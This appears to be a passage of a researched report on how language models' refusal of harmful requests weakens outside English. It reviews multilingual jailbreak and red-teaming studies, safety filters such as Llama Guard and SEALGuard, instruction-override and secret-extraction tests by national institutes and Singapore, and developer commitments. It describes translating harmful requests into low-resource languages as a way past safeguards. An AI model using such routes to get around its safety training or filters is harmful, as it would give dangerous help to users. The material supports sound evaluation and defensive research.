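Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures are failures of detection, but most of Qwen's are not. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests, yet Qwen still failed to refuse more than half of all the harmful requests after the direction was added. Qwen seems either to be poor at turning the signal into a refusal in Amharic or to know too little Amharic to write one. The paper's title, which attributes the failures to action and not representation, is therefore too simple. The text concludes only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

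Models can also refuse in these languages for reasons unrelated to harm. Qwen2.5 refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so most of its Yoruba refusals probably had little to do with harm. Some may have been replies that it couldn't understand the question. The judge had to separate those from real refusals, and that sorting is uncertain. On the Munich team's test, the same model complied with 74.0% of the harmful Yoruba requests, while the Abu Dhabi judge's labels imply 56.5%.

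Together, the studies suggest that refusal breaks down to different degrees in different languages. In languages such as German or Thai, the model has the same refusal mechanism as in English but sometimes fails to trigger it. In Swahili or Telugu it has a weaker version that responds to obvious harm, and in Amharic, Bashkir and Tajik little of the mechanism works reliably. This is consistent with the view that pretraining limits what safety training can achieve, although none of these experiments varied the pretraining. Nearly all the results of the five multilingual studies also come from open models from 2024 with at most 14 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't record the activations of GPT-4 or Claude, so only the companies could check whether their own models fail in the same way.

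## Whether the gap persists in models of 2025 and 2026

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether newer models still refuse less reliably outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (May 2026), Max Zhang, Ameen Patel, Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford University re-ran the MultiJail test, which native speakers translated. More than a third of the model set-ups they tried did worst in English. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten models in 78 low-resource languages and found unsafe responses to roughly 22% to 44% of the requests they had answered safely in English. The two studies used different languages and formulas, which probably explains much of the conflict. In some languages, models also look safe only because they don't understand the request.

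### MultiJail on sixteen newer models

The Stanford group tested 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. Most are small, fast, cheap versions, and a few date from 2024. The group ran each model at up to four settings for randomness in word choice, which made 61 configurations. It tested each configuration on 315 requests in each of ten languages and sent every request ten times, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

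GPT-5.2 scored each response from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The group counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe, so a refusal that still gave some useful detail counted as unsafe. They excluded the 0.7% of responses that were invalid or missing.

Across all ten languages, the unsafe rate was 2.3–4.4% for the Claude configurations, about 3% for DeepSeek's, 4.2–6.6% for OpenAI's, 3.5–11.8% for Gemini's and 5.3–28.1% for Grok's. GPT-4 averaged about 6% outside English when Deng and colleagues ran the same test in 2023, so OpenAI's small newer models did about as well as its best model of that time. However, GPT-5.2 may be a stricter judge than GPT-4 was in the 2023 test.

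### Separating the causes of an unsafe response

An unsafe rate can't show whether a model is lax in general, the request is hard, or the language is the problem. To separate these, the group used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the student is a model configuration, the question is a harmful request, and the right answer is a safe response. For configuration $j$, request $i$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe response is

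$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other terms are:

- $\theta_j$, how safe the configuration is overall
- $\delta_{jL}$, how much safer or less safe it is in language $L$ than that
- $\beta_i$, how hard the request is to answer safely in English
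- $\gamma_L$, how much harder the language makes every request, for every model
- $\tau_{iL}$, the extra difficulty of this request in this language that the other terms leave unexplained
- $\alpha_i$, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

The paper uses "cross-lingual safety gap" to mean $\tau$, which is narrower than the usual meaning, a difference between two unsafe rates. The group sets $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ to zero for English.

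In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, a configuration with a safety of 3 receives a request with a difficulty of 0.5. In English, safety exceeds difficulty by 2.5, and the chance of a safe response is 92%. Suppose Swahili adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every request, and the configuration is 0.3 weaker in Swahili. The difference falls to 1.7 and the chance to 85%. If this request also has a $\tau$ of 1.5 in Swahili, perhaps because the translation hides the request's meaning, the chance falls to 55%.

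The equation alone can't distinguish all these terms, because raising $\gamma$ by 1 and lowering every $\tau$ in that language by 1 gives the same predictions. The group therefore chose as anchors the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and assumed their $\tau$ was close to zero. They also assumed most other $\tau$ values were near zero unless the data clearly showed otherwise.

Picking the anchors is the weakest step. The group tested it on simulated data, where they knew which requests behaved differently across languages. When half of the requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, at most 27% were wrong. The estimates of $\tau$ for individual requests are therefore rough.

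The group then hid a fifth of the data and tried to predict it. Predictions based only on a request's language had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The equation reached 0.89 without $\tau$ and 0.94 with it. Across these 61 configurations, language alone was a poor predictor of whether a response would be safe, but some requests were much harder in particular languages. Javanese had the largest share of such requests (44%), followed by Swahili (34%) and the other seven languages (17–27%). Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$.

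In Javanese, Swahili and Bengali, models were also more likely to answer the same request safely on some runs and unsafely on others. Studies that sent each request once, including the main tests of 2023, may therefore be less reliable in those languages.

### Models that did worst in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe rate in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. OpenAI's models still followed the older pattern, and many of them did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

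The figure of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because configurations of one model behave almost identically. When the group kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models did worst in English. DeepSeek's four configurations are all the same model. Its unsafe rate is about 3%, or roughly nine of the 315 requests, so different results on a few requests could change which language does worst.

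Grok's reversal is too large for that explanation. The table gives combined percentages for its 16 configurations, in English and the three low-resource languages. For the last column, the group removed responses in which Grok failed to understand the language and requests that xAI's service blocked.

| Language | Unsafe | Failed to understand | Unsafe after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0 | 0.6 | 22.3 |
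| Javanese | 15.4 | 4.0 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 14.7 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 12.3 | 0.7 | 12.5 |

Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without a separate reasoning stage, which were unsafe 35% of the time in English and 19% in Bengali. For the reasoning versions, the rates were 10% and 7%.

GPT-4.1 mini sorted the responses for the third column. It can't be very accurate, because it flagged 288 English responses as failures to understand English, but the errors would have to be far larger to reverse the result. Garbled text, which had made Vicuna look safe in Bengali in 2023, was rare in Grok's responses. The group also read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that did worst in English, and found that the models complied in detail in English but refused briefly in the low-resource languages.

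The comprehension check doesn't settle whether Grok recognised the harm, because it counts every refusal as evidence of understanding. A model that refuses anything alarming in a language it reads poorly would pass, and other models do behave this way. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) ran the harmful and harmless questions of XSTest in English and 11 other languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused the harmful questions about equally often in all of them, but it refused 6.4% of the harmless questions in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others. Grok may be doing something similar, which MultiJail can't show but a test with harmless questions would.

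The judge could also have missed harm in the weaker languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), responses were translated into English and judged again, and the share labelled harmful rose from 51% to 59% in Swahili and from 47% to 57% in Igbo. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that joint testing by several governments also found that judge models diverged from human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A proportionally similar error to the one in Swahili would raise Grok's Swahili rate from 15% to about 17%, still well below its English rate. So the judge probably explains some but not all of the reversal.

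Developers may also have trained on MultiJail, which has been public since October 2023. They could easily have used all ten languages, which would lower the rates in all of them and hide any gap in languages the test leaves out. Such training would not explain why Grok does so badly in English.

MultiJail also covers only three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and GPT-4 already did fairly well in them in 2023. GPT-4 did far worse in Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which the test doesn't include. The Stanford result therefore gives little evidence about the languages in which the problem was worst.

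To see whether the reversal was specific to MultiJail, the group ran 53 of the configurations once on part of XSafety. Again 22 did worst in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that set and eight of OpenAI's had joined it. Most of XSafety's English items are translations from Chinese, so the reversal can't come only from tests first written in English. But the change in models suggests that the test considerably affects which models do worst in English.

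### Ten models in 78 low-resource languages

Migone asked a different question: if a model answers a request safely in English, how often does it answer the translation unsafely? For each language the measure is

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{\text{requests safe in English but unsafe in the other language}}{\text{requests safe in English}}$$

The mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Excluding requests that already got an unsafe answer in English separates the effect of translation from a model's general tendency to give unsafe answers.

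However, the formula ignores requests that got unsafe responses in English but safe ones in translation, so it can't detect a reversal like Grok's. If a model's responses vary from run to run, it will have a bypass rate above zero even in a language where it is as safe as in English. Rates of 22% and more are probably too high for this variation to be the main cause, unless the models were often unsafe in English.

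The formula also scores each model on a different set of requests. Suppose two models get the same 100 requests, 30 of them hard. In English, model P answers all 100 safely, while model Q complies with the 30 hard ones. After translation, both comply with the 30 hard requests and seven others.

| Model | Unsafe in English | Unsafe after translation | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0% | 37% | 37 of 100 = 37% |
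| Q | 30% | 37% | 7 of 70 = 10% |

Model P is at least as safe as Q in both languages but has a much higher bypass rate. Migone computed the rate from the same responses using three ways of choosing which requests to condition on, and nine of the ten models changed rank. His results are therefore good evidence that the gap exists, but a poor basis for deciding which model is safest.

Translation is the other difficulty. The ranking of language families by risk was broadly similar across models, but Migone found that this ranking was confounded with how badly the translations had degenerated. Some languages may look risky because the translation system handles them badly, but the differences between models remained under every control he applied. Garbled text may also hide unsafe behaviour. In a May 2026 test of South African languages and Swahili, better translation raised unsafe rates.

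Migone has a commercial interest in the subject. He is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (2026), a division of the translation company Welocalize that sells multilingual data for training AI and would benefit if developers bought more of it to close the gap. The October paper probably builds on Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots*, a white paper from November 2025 with nearly the same title and the same number of models and languages. According to Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), that earlier work relied on commercial machine translation with sampled checks, and an automated grader labelled more than 210,000 responses. In the October paper's favour, Migone himself reports the translation problem and the unstable rankings, neither of which helps Welo Data sell its data.

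### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether each response was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. Their test has 400 harmful requests in English, 172 adapted from public lists and 228 written for Nigerian settings. A native Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation of the requests into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated them into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

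The team sent every request to six models and scored a 30% sample of the responses, or 120 per model in each language. Two native speakers labelled each response, and a third person settled disagreements. The table gives percentages of all responses in the sample.

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Unsafe, Pidgin | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
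| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 48 | 68 | 28 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 12 | 98 | 92 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 23 | 50 | 72 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 74 | 31 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 46 | 82 | 8 | 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 28 | 99 | 8 | 87 |

Qwen3 had the lowest unsafe rate in Yoruba, at 1%, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests and refused 1%, so most of its responses neither helped nor refused. Llama 3.1 8B often just repeated the request. In Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, the unsafe rate fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba. If all its harmful responses were to requests it had understood, it responded harmfully to about nine tenths of those requests in both languages, so it was no safer in Yoruba.

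GPT-4o mini shows the original kind of gap. It understood at least 72% of the Yoruba requests, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of unsafe responses more than doubled. Llama 3.3 70B refused 38% of requests in English and none in Yoruba.

Gemini 2.0 Flash kept its refusals better than any other model, with refusal rates of 69% in English and 55% in Yoruba. The paper's abstract pairs the 69% with rates as low as 0% in Yoruba, but the two figures come from different models.

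Poor understanding is a smaller problem in Pidgin, so the gap is easier to interpret there. Qwen3 understood 87% of the Pidgin requests, and its unsafe rate rose from 13% in English to 28% in Pidgin. Llama 3.3 70B's unsafe rate rose from 16% to 31%, although it refused almost as often in Pidgin (36%) as in English (38%). Its gap came mainly from its responses to requests it did not refuse, many of which were harmless in English, while about half were harmful in Pidgin.

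The labels for understanding are not fully consistent. GPT-4o mini surely understands more than half of English requests, so the labellers probably did not count its short refusals as showing understanding. Yet Gemini refused far more often and scored 98% for understanding. The definition of harm was also broad enough to include overly positive generalisations about an ethnic group. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 date from 2025. The other four models are from 2024, and one of them, Aya 101, was already weak in English.

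### Gemini in four West African languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested a newer Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of 14 harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The order roughly follows how much text each language has online.

This evidence is much weaker than it looks. With 14 requests per language, one response moves a rate by seven points, so the order of the four languages could easily be chance. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages came with added context, so the test can't separate the effect of language from that of wording. The software counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained English phrases it was looking for or was very short, so a longer refusal in Hausa would have counted as compliance.

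Faruna also introduces a measure of the proportional drop in refusals from English to another language, $1 - R_L / R_{\text{en}}$, where $R$ is the refusal rate. But the published values, which range from 0.35 for Yoruba to 0.55 for Igala, are the differences between the two rates. The formula would give about 0.39 and 0.61.

Gemini 2.0 Flash also refused 55% of Anyanwu and colleagues' Yoruba requests, but native speakers who read the responses found only 6% harmful. A lower refusal rate therefore does not necessarily mean that more people get dangerous help. Faruna did not measure harm or understanding, so that study cannot show whether they did.

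Two newer tests could improve on this. *TukaBench* (2026) covers English and seven African languages and adapts its requests to local settings. It leaves out requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so it will be harder than most tests but poorly suited to comparing GPT-5.2 with other models. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages and includes both harmful and harmless prompts, so its results can show whether a model recognises harm or refuses anything unfamiliar.

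### Which models and languages still show a gap

Neuwinger and colleagues made the broadest comparison of recent open models, translating the requests in WildGuard, a public safety test, and sending them to eight models. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe in English and in eleven of the other languages, alphabetically from Albanian to Estonian. The researchers left out garbled responses, so the figures are closer to the percentage of understandable responses that were unsafe.

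| Model | English | Average of eleven others | Worst of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 (Amharic) |
| gpt-oss | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 (Amharic) |
| Gemma 31B | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.8 (Chinese) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.7 (Amharic) |
| Apertus 8B | 6.3 | 10.0 | 15.0 (Chinese) |
| Olmo 32B | 4.1 | 10.7 | 17.6 (Albanian) |
| Apertus 70B | 4.3 | 13.9 | 20.6 (Bulgarian) |
| Llama 70B | 11.9 | 5.2 | 12.2 (Chinese) |

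Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss have almost no gap on this test, even in Amharic. When Aziz and colleagues tested the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, from 2024, it refused almost no harmful requests in Amharic. The two tests used different requests and judges, but a change this large probably reflects real progress. Better training of both kinds could explain it, and so could the newer models' larger size.

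Olmo and the two first-generation Apertus models, whose developers publish their training data, still have a clear gap. Apertus 1.5 narrowed it to under one point on average. Llama was unsafe more often in English than in ten of the eleven other languages, so the reversal that the Stanford group found in Grok also occurs in an open model from another company. Chinese was the worst of the eleven languages for Llama, Gemma and the older Apertus 8B, although it has far more text online than Albanian or Amharic.

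Small open models from 2024 remain the clearest cases of the gap. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of harmful XSTest questions in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found that the same model's gap in Bengali also appeared in Hindi, Swahili, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave unsafe responses to 35 of 375 requests across the five languages. These weaknesses still matter because people can download such models and keep using them long after newer ones appear.

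Among closed models, Claude and OpenAI's small models still tended to be less safe outside English on MultiJail, though only by a few points. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no measurable gap in harmful answers in Yoruba or Pidgin, and Grok's weakness is mainly in English. Results are least certain for languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and for most of the 78 that Migone tested, where native speakers have checked few of the translations or responses.

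## What AI companies and governments did about it

Some developers now test their models for unsafe responses in several languages, and governments have begun to run their own tests. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, safety training still rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few well-resourced languages. In February 2026 several of the largest developers made a voluntary promise to evaluate their models in more languages.

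### What developers publish

In their 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues looked at what developers had written about their own models. They started from the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes. For 24 of these, the developer had published a system report, a document that describes how it built and tested the model. Twenty of the 24 models supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke bad behaviour in order to find weaknesses.)

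The survey cites Meta's Llama 3, Cohere and OpenAI as examples of a concerted but still limited effort. Three of its five authors work at Cohere's research lab, so they have a stake in one of these examples. The count also covers only what developers chose to report. A company may have trained its model to refuse harmful requests in Thai without mentioning it, and a customer in Thailand would have no way of knowing.

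In September 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic tested the model on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. With no added instructions, 5.3% of the responses were unsafe. With the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat app, 0.5% were. When Anthropic sent harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the same languages, the model refused none without the added instructions and 0.34% with them, so it wasn't avoiding unsafe responses by refusing everything.

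The 5.3% isn't comparable with the rates on MultiJail. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the responses it counted as unsafe were refusals that went on to give related details. It also ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

All these figures combine the seven languages, so they can't show whether there is a gap between them. If Anthropic sent equal numbers of requests in each language, an overall rate of 5.3% could mean 5.3% in every language, or 4% in six and 13% in the seventh. None of the seven is a low-resource language under either of the two common schemes. The tests leave out Bengali, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, where researchers have found some of the widest gaps. The part of the document describing these tests cites Anthropic's earlier system cards but no academic study of the language gap.

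### Filters that read the request first

A company can also use a detector like Taiwan's Breeze Guard as a filter that blocks harmful requests. Retraining a filter leaves the chatbot's other abilities intact, whereas several of the experiments that retrained the chatbot itself weakened them. But a filter trained mainly in English may also be weak in other languages.

Shan, Yang and two colleagues in Melbourne measured this in *SEALGuard* (2025) for two filters, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. They built a collection of 266,444 prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, of which about 169,000 are harmless, 81,000 are harmful and 16,000 are jailbreaks. Llama Guard caught 59% of the harmful prompts in English, 50% of the multilingual ones and 41% of the multilingual jailbreaks. OpenAI's service fell much further, from 60% in English to 29% for multilingual harmful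 prompts and 22% for multilingual jailbreaks.

The group's own filter, SEALGuard, caught 97% of harmful prompts, and 99% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. It is adapted from SeaLLM, the family of Southeast Asian models that also featured in the MultiJail study. Training SeaLLM to sort prompts raised its F1 score from 26% to 98%. This suggests that a good command of the languages wasn't enough without examples of what to flag.

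The comparison favours SEALGuard, because the same group built the filter and the test. Llama Guard's 59% in English is also oddly low, since its developers had measured 95% accuracy on English data. The new test may count as harmful some things that Llama Guard's rules don't cover.

The 99% also depends on how common harmful prompts are. They make up about 36% of the collection. If the test had the same mix, SEALGuard must have wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the harmless prompts. If one request in 1,000 were harmful in real use, then at the same rates the filter would block 97 of the 100 harmful requests in every 100,000, along with about 560 harmless ones. Most of the blocked requests would be harmless, though a company might well accept that.

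Shan and Yang cite the Brown study and MultiJail as reasons to build a multilingual filter, but they misread both. They treat the Brown team's combined 79% as the rate for a single translation, and the 81% and 41% they quote from MultiJail come from tests with added jailbreaks.

### The New Delhi commitments

Companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at an international AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. *The Big Picture*, a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among those that joined, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. It lists no Chinese developer.

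The first of two commitments is to gather evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second, in the Frontier Model Forum's summary, is about making models work better in many languages and creating tests for languages and cultures that existing ones neglect. Fortune (2026) describes both as voluntary.

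This wording covers far more than safety, so a company could honour it by checking how well its model answers exam questions in Tamil without testing whether the model refuses harmful requests in Tamil. Six months after the summit, Anthropic's September document included results on MILU, a knowledge test for Indian languages, but its harmful-request tests covered only one Indian language, Hindi.

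In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the language commitment as "a massive step forward" but worried that companies would treat it as a formality. They work for civil society groups and universities in the United States, Europe and India. They credit the commitment to years of research and advocacy, but not to any particular study of the safety gap. They consider the available tests inadequate because many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark and many items are translations that miss local circumstances. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly, and they want evaluators whom the companies didn't choose.

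### Industry advice on the gravest risks

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 covers the risks that worry developers most: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and advanced cyberattacks. Tests for these risks are especially concentrated in English. The Forum advises measuring both whether the model complied and its uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could already do. For a Korean speaker, that means comparing the model's answers with what a web search in Korean would find. A response in poor Hausa that complies but contains nothing usable would count for little. Souly and colleagues made much the same point when they objected to yes-or-no labels.

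Some technical knowledge is easier to find in languages other than English, so testing a model for dangerous abilities only in English may understate what it can provide.

Since nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers. A few priority languages would get full testing, a second group would get basic testing, and the rest would get a minimum safety standard and some research money. Tests against deliberate attacks should cover more languages than other tests, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers speak. The Brown team made that point about GPT-4 in 2023.

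The Forum also asks developers to test the model and the finished product separately, because it isn't clear whether safety weakens outside English in the model, in the filters around it, or in both. The SEALGuard results suggest that filters are part of the problem, at least in the case of the two filters the Melbourne group tested.

Secrecy makes it harder to test models in other languages. The test questions can themselves contain dangerous information, and export rules may limit who can see them. Every translator, translation service and labelling platform that handles the questions could leak them. These are good reasons to keep the tests private, but they also mean that outsiders may never see how a model responded to the most dangerous requests in Urdu or Vietnamese. Graders are also hard to find, because few people have both native fluency and expertise in a subject such as biology.

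The brief contains no test results, sets no deadlines, and doesn't identify which companies follow which practice. It cites Shen and colleagues and the 2026 Stanford study as evidence that safety weakens outside English, and XSafety on how few languages the existing tests cover. It doesn't cite the Brown study or MultiJail, although the Stanford group built its main experiment on MultiJail.

### The joint test by national institutes

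*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and similar public bodies. Singapore led the test, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

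The full set has 699 prompts in each language. They cover privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, plus 251 attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Some prompts are harmless. Native speakers checked the translations, a judge model labelled the responses, and people at the institutes reviewed the labels and changed those they disagreed with. The measure was the share of acceptable responses, meaning those both safe and relevant, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share that were unsafe.

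On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes didn't reveal which model was which. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Both models did worst on attempts to override instructions, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in that category. On privacy, though, English was about 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 points for the other.

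The set-up may have lowered the scores for overriding instructions in every language. Normally an application's instructions and the user's message reach the model separately, but the institutes combined them into a single message, which makes it harder for a model to tell which to obey.

The results for the judge model are probably the most useful to other researchers. Its labels differed from the human ones for 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and by more than 5% in Farsi, French and Korean. A judge that is wrong about nearly a fifth of the Japanese responses can't reliably measure a gap of 10 points unless its errors cancel. The disputed responses most often opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge tended to rate these as safe, so a study that relied on it alone would overstate how safe the models were.

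The models' refusals were also indirect in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, which the reviewers attributed to politeness. Software that counts refusals by searching for stock phrases, as Faruna's did for West African languages, could easily miss such refusals.

Canada's institute, which tested Cantonese, found no real gap with English. But it used only the prompts on privacy and intellectual property, not the attempts to override instructions, which had the worst results in other languages. It also judged the responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants living under Canadian law. Some prompts weren't valid tests in that setting because what they asked about wasn't illegal or harmful there.

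The institutes acknowledge that they ran each prompt only once in most languages and had few reviewers per language. Their translators kept English names unchanged, as the guidelines required, and the report lists the resulting mixture of languages as a weakness. The report describes the lag outside English as "common understanding". Its 14 references include a literature survey on multilingual models and a policy paper from Cohere, but none of the three studies of October 2023.

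The institutes have since moved on to testing AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* covers their third joint exercise, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. A common approach to multilingual testing is still one of its aims.

### Singapore's red-teaming exercises

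Singapore has also twice brought people from across Asia together to look for weaknesses in language models by hand. The first exercise, in late 2024, focused on cultural stereotypes. According to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) from IMDA, the country's regulator for digital industries, 54 experts from nine countries tried to draw biased responses from four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote as ordinary users would, first in English and then separately in a language of their region. They submitted 2,209 responses, and trained labellers agreed that 1,335 were biased. Another 308 people took part online.

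Regional-language prompts made up 69.4% of the successful attempts, which IMDA treats as a sign that safeguards are weaker in those languages. Because this is a share of successes, not a success rate, it would rise if participants wrote more or better prompts in their own language, even if the models were equally biased in English and regional languages. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced the figure. The report's method draws on general red-teaming literature from Anthropic and Microsoft.

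The second exercise, in January 2026, allows a better comparison because it counted attempts. As IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated applications, in English and in a regional language. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 or on SEA-LION, a version of it that AI Singapore adapted for Southeast Asia. IMDA sorted the attempts into four broad types and reports these success rates in percent:

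| Type of attempt | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Second | 21.6 | 52.5 |
| Third | 37.6 | 26.3 |
| Fourth | 46.3 | 47.3 |

The first type succeeded clearly more often outside English, and the second more than twice as often. The third worked better in English, and the fourth worked almost equally well in both. IMDA's wording is more one-sided than its numbers. For the fourth type, it writes that the English applications consistently put their safeguards first and that the regional ones were unable to, although the results differed by only one point.

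IMDA also concludes that further security training in English can't fix leaks in regional languages, which may be true, but the exercise didn't test any training. Keeping a password secret is different from refusing to help with a crime, because here the application's instructions told the model what to protect. The report cites MultiJail as background on how models treat languages differently, but gets two of the four authors' names wrong.

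The languages these tests cover depend largely on who takes part. The joint test included languages for which the institutions had native speakers, and Singapore assigned one regional language to each country.

| Test | Languages besides English |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmful requests, 2026 | Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian |
| Joint test by national institutes | Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu |
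| Singapore, 2024 | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Tamil (online only), Thai, Vietnamese |
| Singapore, 2026 | Burmese, Chinese, Filipino, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Khmer, Korean, Lao, Malay, Thai, Vietnamese |

Singapore's second exercise reached Burmese, Khmer and Lao, which few academic studies cover. But Swahili, one of the weakest languages in the joint test, is the only sub-Saharan African language in any of the four tests. None of the tests includes Bengali or any of the four languages in which the Brown team found GPT-4 least reliable: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

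## Who put the problem on the research agenda

The three multilingual studies of October 2023 suggest that researchers studying languages other than English spotted a problem that American AI companies had overlooked. The case for crediting researchers based outside English-speaking countries is weaker. Two of the studies came from Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Singapore, but the third, which attracted most of the attention, came from Brown University in the United States.

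### Four meanings of "working outside English"

The phrase could describe a researcher's first language, place of work, language of publication or language of study. First languages are mostly unknown, because papers and staff pages list employers and degrees but rarely first languages, which can't be inferred from surnames. The language of publication doesn't distinguish the groups, because all of them wrote in English, including the Tsinghua group whose test was entirely in Chinese.

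They do differ under the other two meanings. The table covers the three October studies, the Chinese test that XSafety built on, and the follow-up from Johns Hopkins University.

| Study | Authors' workplaces | Languages besides English | Requests began in | Translation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua, April 2023 | Beijing | Chinese | Chinese | None | 15, Chinese and American |
| XSafety | Hong Kong, Shenzhen | Nine | Mostly Chinese | Google, then professionals | Four American |
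| Brown | Providence, Rhode Island | Twelve | English | Google | GPT-4 |
| MultiJail | Singapore, Hangzhou, Hong Kong | Nine | English | Native speakers | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three open models |
| Johns Hopkins, January 2024 | Baltimore | Eighteen | English | Machine | GPT-4, Llama 2 |

Several of these labels oversimplify. Researchers in Singapore work in English, and the Singapore lab behind MultiJail belonged to Alibaba, a Chinese company. Yue Deng, the first author, was in a doctoral programme run jointly by that lab and Nanyang Technological University. The corresponding author, Zhang Wenxuan, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong before joining Alibaba in Singapore, according to a staff page at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

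The Brown paper came from an American university, but its first author, Zheng Xin Yong, had already spent years working on languages other than English. According to his short biography on Underline, a site for conference videos, he led a group on multilingual modelling at BigScience, an open collaboration that trained a multilingual language model. He then formed a research group on systems for Southeast Asian languages. In March 2023 he and other researchers published a study of whether language models could mix languages the way many people in Southeast Asia do.

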